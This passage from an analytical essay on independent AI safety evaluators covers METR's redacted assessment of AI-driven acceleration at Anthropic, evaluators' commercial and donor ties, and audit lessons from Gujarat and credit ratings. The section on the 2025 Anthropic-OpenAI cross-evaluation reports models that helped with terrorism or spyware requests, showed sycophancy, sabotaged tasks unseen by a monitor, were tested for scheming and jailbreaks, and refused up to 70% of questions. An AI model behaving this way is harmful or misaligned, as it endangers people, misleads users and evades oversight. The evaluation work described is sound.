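Trade secrets are not among the three kinds of material, although developers worry about them a great deal. The Forum's open letter allows companies to redact intellectual property. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk, a person familiar with negotiations between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters, in a story published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If a company has found a way to improve its models much faster, both its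 rivals and anyone trying to judge whether its safety work can keep up would want to know how.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. An AI that helps to build its successor could shorten the time available for noticing and fixing dangers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

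On 5 November METR published its conclusions. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

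METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. By its subjective estimate, AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed by October 2026. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was less sure of this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

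METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left in the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

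Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for competitors, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

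McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a competitor could probably use a detailed account of what had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The argument would justify withholding almost any persuasive evidence, and only people who have seen that evidence can judge whether each deletion was necessary. Still, Anthropic did not use its rights to hide the central finding, even though the finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

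### The August risk report

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and the private one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

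The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could take "not yet" to mean 1.3, and would not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

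This is a mild case of slanting by selection, whether or not anyone intended it. METR found it because it could compare the two versions, and it was free to publish its objection. No outsider could have found it from the public report alone, because that report contained no error.

### What readers can check and what a second evaluator could add

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
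|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast | The published analysis and its assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI caused most of the increase | METR's account of interviews and staff polls | Redacted evidence on other explanations |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight | METR's statement of its own uncertainty | The redacted analysis of bottlenecks |

Readers can do the most with the benchmark analysis. METR's confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything had changed, to 2.9, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

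Anyone can also test Anthropic's released models. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Evidence from the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders cannot test those models.

The interviews and polls are weaker evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight because an employee who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

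A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the judgements that METR found hardest, such as choosing assumptions and searching for bottlenecks. Given METR's changes of mind, another competent team might well reach a different conclusion. The second evaluator could also ask to test the unreleased models directly, and report whether it thought each redaction was justified. But if both teams used figures that Anthropic had selected, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. And if Anthropic could redact both reports under the same contract, it could remove the same evidence from both, so adding a second evaluator would make the conclusions more credible without making more of the evidence public.

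Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a more basic reason to make the evidence public. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Until evaluators agree on methods, other researchers need to see the evidence to check whether a particular method works.

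### Making omissions visible

Visible redactions help readers even if the contents stay secret. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports contain an awkward finding, which the developer always deletes, and that it also deletes genuine secrets from 24 of the other 80. If deletions leave no trace, readers have to assume that every report has a 20% chance of having lost an awkward finding. If the evaluators mark the deletions, readers can trust the 56 untouched reports, and the chance that a redacted report lost an awkward finding rises to 45% (20 out of 44). Readers could then tell the 20 from the 24 if the evaluators stated honestly whether the deletions affect their conclusions.

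METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment states the opposite. Readers can therefore trust the earlier report's published evidence more, although METR wrote both.

Marks and statements are most useful when the evaluator has seen the unredacted text. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage risk. When Anthropic revised a later sabotage report in early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. A joint report could similarly list the changes made after the developer commented, so that readers could see whether any findings had been softened, for example from "severe" to "notable".

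Redaction marks show only where someone removed text, so a company can avoid them by leaving information out of a report from the start. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR noted this and wrote that it had not reviewed whether leaving out the underlying data was appropriate. METR (2026) did judge that the part of the report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was such weak evidence.

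Fixed publication dates stop arguments over redactions from becoming a way to delay a report. If the parties haven't settled a passage by the deadline, the evaluator publishes the report with that passage blacked out and restores it if the company later consents. In November, METR published a week after its access ended, so delay was not the problem.

METR's newer work at Anthropic has better terms than the November assessment, which the company had arranged earlier and separately. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined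 redactions, but METR can criticise these publicly without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started on that level by reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report. If evaluators on the lowest and highest levels wrote a joint report, Anthropic could block the whole report by withholding its approval from the lower-level evaluator, unless the higher-level one could publish alone. The partners would need to tell readers about both contracts.

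As a stronger safeguard, the evaluator could deposit the full report with a second body when it sends the report to the developer. The second body could compare the full and public versions and announce whether the cuts had changed the meaning. It would also have a copy if the evaluator later came under pressure. The Canadian proposal already allows evaluators to share sensitive results with trusted governments and oversight bodies. A developer might object that every extra copy can leak, and a government that received one could suppress it or use it for other purposes. The evaluator's government would find it harder to silence a body in another country, but the developer's government might forbid the transfer.

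Nobody has announced such an arrangement for the METR report. The thezvi article endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A much easier precaution is to publish a digital fingerprint of the unredacted report, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single word would produce a different code. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would let later investigators confirm that they had the original.

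### Disclosing a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether a conflict of interest does less harm when people know about it and can allow for it. Volunteers saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating their value accurately. They were advised by other volunteers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

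Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 on average, compared with about $16.50 from those without one. When the advisers knew that recipients had been warned of the conflict, they suggested about $24. Recipients discounted this advice more heavily, but not by enough, and earned less than recipients who knew nothing of the conflict. Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and may also exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect.

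In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure. Partners in a joint evaluation could therefore disclose each other's conflicts of interest.

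Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial if the summary said a drug company had funded it, even when the trial's methods were rigorous. Readers could likewise distrust a careful AI evaluation because the evaluator disclosed a tie to a developer.

The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to decline it, and their advice was less biased.

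These were mostly brief experiments with strangers, whereas an AI evaluator has a reputation to protect and expert readers who may notice exaggeration. But the difference between conflicts an adviser can avoid and those it can't still applies. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, and a disclosure rule would give them another reason not to. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evaluators can sell their shares, but they can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer, and disclosing that dependence doesn't remove it.

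## Commercial ties of AI evaluators

Evaluators may depend on AI companies for access, fees, free computing and future jobs. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some get money from the developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of donors, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. The study could count only disclosed ties, so the true number is probably higher.

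### Fees and free computing

Three of the best-known evaluators disagree about taking money from companies. METR refuses it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks the companies it works for to pay it, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, is funded mainly by donations but also sells its work at prices at least as high as a consultant's (Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the customers).

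| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies | Refuses them | Usually asks for the market rate | Accepts them alongside donations |
| Main safeguard | No donations from staff of frontier AI companies | No fee that depends on the result | Looks for full editorial control of what it publishes |
| Remaining conflicts | Discloses them in its reports | Keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation | Discloses sponsors and their access to data |

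Apollo bans fees that depend on the result, so a company can't buy a particular conclusion in advance, but a company that dislikes its report can still hire someone else next time. METR avoids that problem, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that the free computing and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations with AI companies "cordial".

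METR has been unusually frank about how this affected its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR explains that it let companies leave the project without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. It contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

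Leaving out a weak claim is close to ordinary scientific caution. The option to leave silently is more worrying, because a company that disliked the direction of the work could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. In return, the companies had no right to approve the final report, a right they had held under some of METR's earlier contracts, and METR stands by the report's conclusions.

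A company can also favour or punish an evaluator through the time it allows, whether or not the evaluator charges for its work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

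### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a hidden commercial tie concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI introduced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark in the company's own demonstration, while other leading models scored less than 2% (Fortune (2025)). The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The first four versions of the benchmark's paper had not mentioned OpenAI's support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that drew attention to the matter.

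Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's sponsorship. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November and received it only shortly before o3 launched.

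Epoch was partly responsible for the secrecy. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

None of these accounts shows that OpenAI used the solutions to raise o3's score. But Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, who wrote that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% score. As a remedy, Epoch prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model solves a quarter of 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 15% to 38%, so the new set could expose only a badly inflated score.

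OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, whereas a developer usually wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A contract that hides the sponsor would be equally misleading in both cases. Epoch now promises to disclose sponsors and their access to data from the start. OpenAI is still an Epoch customer, and one of its 2026 contracts is for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

### Donors, shares and other business

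Donations can free an evaluator from depending on companies, but they may make it depend on donors instead. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's UK AISI. Epoch relies much more on a single donor, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation. The donations Epoch itemises from it since 2022 add up to $47.8 million, or about 96% of the total Epoch lists. If Coefficient Giving stopped donating, small donors could not replace that money.

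In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest through its donors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Bass argued that this wealth supports METR through Moskovitz's philanthropy, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are curiously positive. The head of Coefficient Giving replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Moskovitz said they were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

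The evidence of financial ties is weaker than Bass suggests. The donors that METR names do not include Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, although the list ends with "many others". Even a proven donation would not by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which also requires evidence that the donor wanted milder findings and got them. Two months later, METR published its assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, a finding that did little to help the company.

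Evaluators may also own shares. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that it will have more money when AI is advancing fast and its work matters most. That makes sense for a research group, and because Epoch holds a range of shares, it has little reason to flatter any one company, but it still has a stake in the industry's success.

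An offer to buy the evaluator would be a much larger temptation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire turned the idea down. In November 2026 OpenAI chose it as one of four embedded evaluators, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce. The refusal is some evidence that money is not Goodfire's main aim, though its owners still know how much a friendly relationship with OpenAI might be worth.

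An evaluator's commercial ties can change after a government has chosen it, as happened with Scale AI. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute agreed to develop new tests with the company, so that the government would not have to build all the testing capacity itself. Scale AI announced that developers could test their models with it and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Even if the tester were neutral, that would let a developer share good results and withhold bad ones. Meta, which builds its own advanced models, later bought a large stake in Scale AI. Any rival that used the arrangement after that would have had its model tested by a company partly owned by a competitor. A government can guard against this by reserving the right to end the agreement if the evaluator's ownership changes.

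An evaluator's other contracts with an AI company may matter more than the payment for the evaluation. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. Auditors have long had the same problem when they sell consulting services to companies they audit.

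### Staff and government institutes

AI companies and their evaluators hire from the same small group of people. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR has to compete directly with the companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

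Curi (2026) describes several such connections in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano. He was still at the American centre in July and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation around the start of September. METR said he joined the board after the investigation had ended.

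These moves can improve evaluations, because a former insider knows which records a company keeps and which of its explanations sound wrong. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator's next job is a greater danger than a past one, because someone who hopes to join a company in a year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and rules about past employers don't address this.

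Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they sign research agreements with the companies they test, and their scientists may want the joint research as much as access to the models. The institutes are also customers and donors of private evaluators. UK AISI supports METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR and Epoch for technical advice. If UK AISI and METR published a joint report, readers might treat METR's participation as an independent check on the government's work, without knowing that UK AISI helps to fund METR.

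### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to AI companies and to the effective altruism movement. The movement's influence had already worried some staff at the American centre in 2024. Some White House officials and AI executives shared the critics' concern about company ties. The White House also preferred to let the industry police itself, which gave it a reason to doubt independent evaluators.

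*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, went much further. It alleged that a network of effective altruists had planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that METR and Redwood Research's 91-page joint report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, was part of that campaign. The evidence consists largely of shared donors, past jobs, political donations and accounts on an online forum, and much of it concerns advocacy groups. It shows that many of these people know each other and share similar worries, but not that the report was wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face had themselves disclosed the incident five weeks before the report was published.

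METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. Companies and safety officials added that AI research has always been a small world, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to judge what the models can do. These are reasonable replies to the charge of commercial influence, but not to that of shared beliefs. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may look harder for alarming results than for reassuring ones. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points to a more ordinary incentive, the attention that frightening discoveries about new models get in the press and on social media. He would separate the organisations that sell evaluations from those that campaign to make them compulsory.

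Sympathy with the movement would lead evaluators to exaggerate dangers, while ties to companies would lead them to play dangers down, so critics can find fault with METR whatever it reports. It is more useful to ask whether someone with neither tie would draw the same conclusion from the same records. Redwood's signature on the Hugging Face report couldn't settle that question for the critics, because they put both organisations in the same movement.

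### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor has no reason to protect the company it is testing. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some filters that would have interfered. They published their findings on 27 August. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exchange.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, played the users in long simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for advice on terrorist attacks, drugs or spyware, usually after a simple direct request. Anthropic's models and all of the OpenAI models except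 o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users. Anthropic judged that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. In another test, Claude models succeeded more often at sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to software that handicapped OpenAI's models.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a user tried to override a developer's instructions, the Claude models followed those instructions better than any other model tested. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more facts. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4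 had the lowest rates.

These results are most persuasive where they favour the rival, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3 and OpenAI had none to rank Claude first at following instructions. The unfavourable results require more caution, because each company used tools built for its own models. Anthropic's software led GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI took some of its prompts from attacks that had worked on its own models, and those prompts could have missed weaknesses that only Claude has. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

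Neither company risked much, because the models were already on sale, the companies showed each other the results before publication, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. Testing an unreleased model would be much more sensitive, since the rival would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

Even access to public models led to a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025 Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Both companies told reporters that this had nothing to do with the tests, Techzine wrote. But testing a model gives a rival access to it, and a commercial dispute can end the testing.

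Anthropic expected exercises like this to remain a small part of its safety work, because they take a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. Elon Musk revived the idea of mutual testing in September 2026 and suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Curi reported that some people thought competition made this unlikely.

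### Whether companies act on outside findings

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's criticism by pointing to GPT-5, which it said was better on sycophancy and misuse. It did not say that Anthropic's tests had caused any of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests made a difference.

Most outside findings get even less of a public response. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which examined 449 evaluation reports released between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Casper and his colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

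For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. Companies may fix problems quietly or without crediting the people who found them, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%. Casper and colleagues documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

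A company that can ignore a finding with few consequences has little reason to use money or favours to suppress it. The lack of proven cases of capture so far may therefore reflect low stakes more than the evaluators' independence. If governments start to block releases because of outside findings, the same fees, shares and job offers will become much more useful to a company that wants a mild report.

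### What a second evaluator adds when both have ties

The earlier calculations showed that a second signature gives much less protection when the same pressure reaches both partners at once. How much less depends on what the partners have in common and on who would dislike the finding.

| Shared tie | Findings at risk in both institutions | What the second evaluator still adds |
|---|---|---|
| The company under test pays or hosts both | Anything that would damage that company | Different skills and a check for honest mistakes |
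| One donor supports both | Anything the donor would dislike | Protection against everyone else, including the developer |
| Both hire from the same companies | Criticism of a likely future employer, and errors that follow from common beliefs | Separate managers and budgets, so nobody can order both to stay silent |

A shared payer is the most dangerous tie between two evaluators when it is also the company under test, because that company has a direct interest in the result and can cut off funding to both at once. A shared donor may be harmless if it has no stake in the company and commits its money for several years. A common hiring pool gives nobody direct control, but it is the hardest tie to remove, and it can make two sincere teams overlook the same thing.

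OpenAI hosts four embedded evaluators and gave each a different subject. For example, Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, while Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Apollo secured a term that bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything that rests only on conversations with employees. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, none of the other three evaluators is assigned to establish it independently.

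An evaluator with commercial ties can also gain credibility by publishing with one that has none. Their joint report can carry both names even if one or both verdicts did not depend on a test. In the earlier example of tests that are right 80% of the time, two independent all-clears make a reader who began with even odds 94% sure that a model is harmless. If the tied partner would have declared the model harmless whatever happened, only the other partner's test counts, and the reader should be 80% sure. If the untied partner also signed without running a test, the reader has learned nothing and should stay at 50%.

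Scale AI's agreement with the US institute made it possible for a developer to borrow the government's credibility. The developer could have said that its model had passed tests designed with the American government, even though a private company had run them and the government might never have seen the results. A partner without commercial ties can protect its reputation by refusing to endorse tests that it neither ran nor repeated.

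Evaluators with commercial ties to a developer may have good enough relations with it to get records and staff interviews that an outsider would never see. A partner without such ties can be useful without that access. University researchers or a foreign institute, for example, could repeat a random sample of the tied team's tests, as long as they, and not the developer or the tied team, picked the sample.

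## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Researchers tried a similar safeguard with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors, and their experiment is the best causal evidence on whether such changes make auditors more honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors. A plant could keep the same auditor for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the necessary measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

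Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, moved about half of 473 plants, chosen by lot, to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit.
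- Staff of engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit and 7% above it, but the colleges found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

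Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limits was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining it. Some cheating continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit when the colleges found 14% in that range.

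Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly too high. Honest reports changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. AI developers have publicly responded to few outside findings, so more honest evaluators might not change developers' behaviour much.

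Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat visits, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no more work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them.

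The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers also ran the lottery and raised the money for the pool. The results therefore show what happens under an honest administrator, but not whether the administrator would stay honest if a minister or an industry wanted a different result.

### Several raters and one paying client

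Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Since the early 1970s, borrowers have paid for most ratings, and investors have read them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings.

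Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. As its share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative about risk. In one calculation, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment grade") ratings where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large. Fitch chose where to expand, so this evidence is weaker than if its expansion had been random, but Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster in industries that were borrowing more or making higher profits.

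Becker and Milbourn think competition made the rating agencies less concerned about their reputations. An agency resists a client's pressure partly to protect its future profits, and it has less to protect if a rival is going to take much of the business anyway. Becker and Milbourn reject another explanation, "ratings shopping", in which a borrower asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes the most favorable. They reject it for corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of them whether or not the borrower paid.

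Shopping for a favorable opinion is a danger when the client can hide the opinions it doesn't want. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed that shopping can bias published ratings even if every agency is honest. Agencies tend to agree about simple assets, so the borrower gains little by shopping. Honest opinions differ more about complex assets, so the most favorable one is further from the truth.

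Suppose the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the client publishes the better of two ratings, that rating will be too favourable by 0.56σ on average. The bias rises to 0.85σ for the best of three and 1.54σ for the best of ten. If the client has to publish all ten, their average has no bias and a standard error of 0.32σ. Extra evaluators therefore improve the published result only if the client can't choose among their reports.

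Honest evaluations of the same AI model can produce different results. Three government institutes' scores for one model differed by more than nine points. A developer could therefore commission several evaluations and publish only the least critical. Registering each evaluation publicly before it starts would show how many reports were never published.

Adding raters does not always lower the quality of ratings, even without such a rule. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and they soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right. A rating of a 20-year bond may go untested for many years. Warnings about rare AI disasters may also go untested for years,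 but a claim that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack may be disproved within days of the model's release.

### Two evaluators and one model

The method of selecting evaluators affects a joint evaluation. In a hypothetical example, two evaluators each discover that a developer's new model has a dangerous ability. Each makes a profit of $100,000, from a fee of $500,000 for work that costs $400,000.

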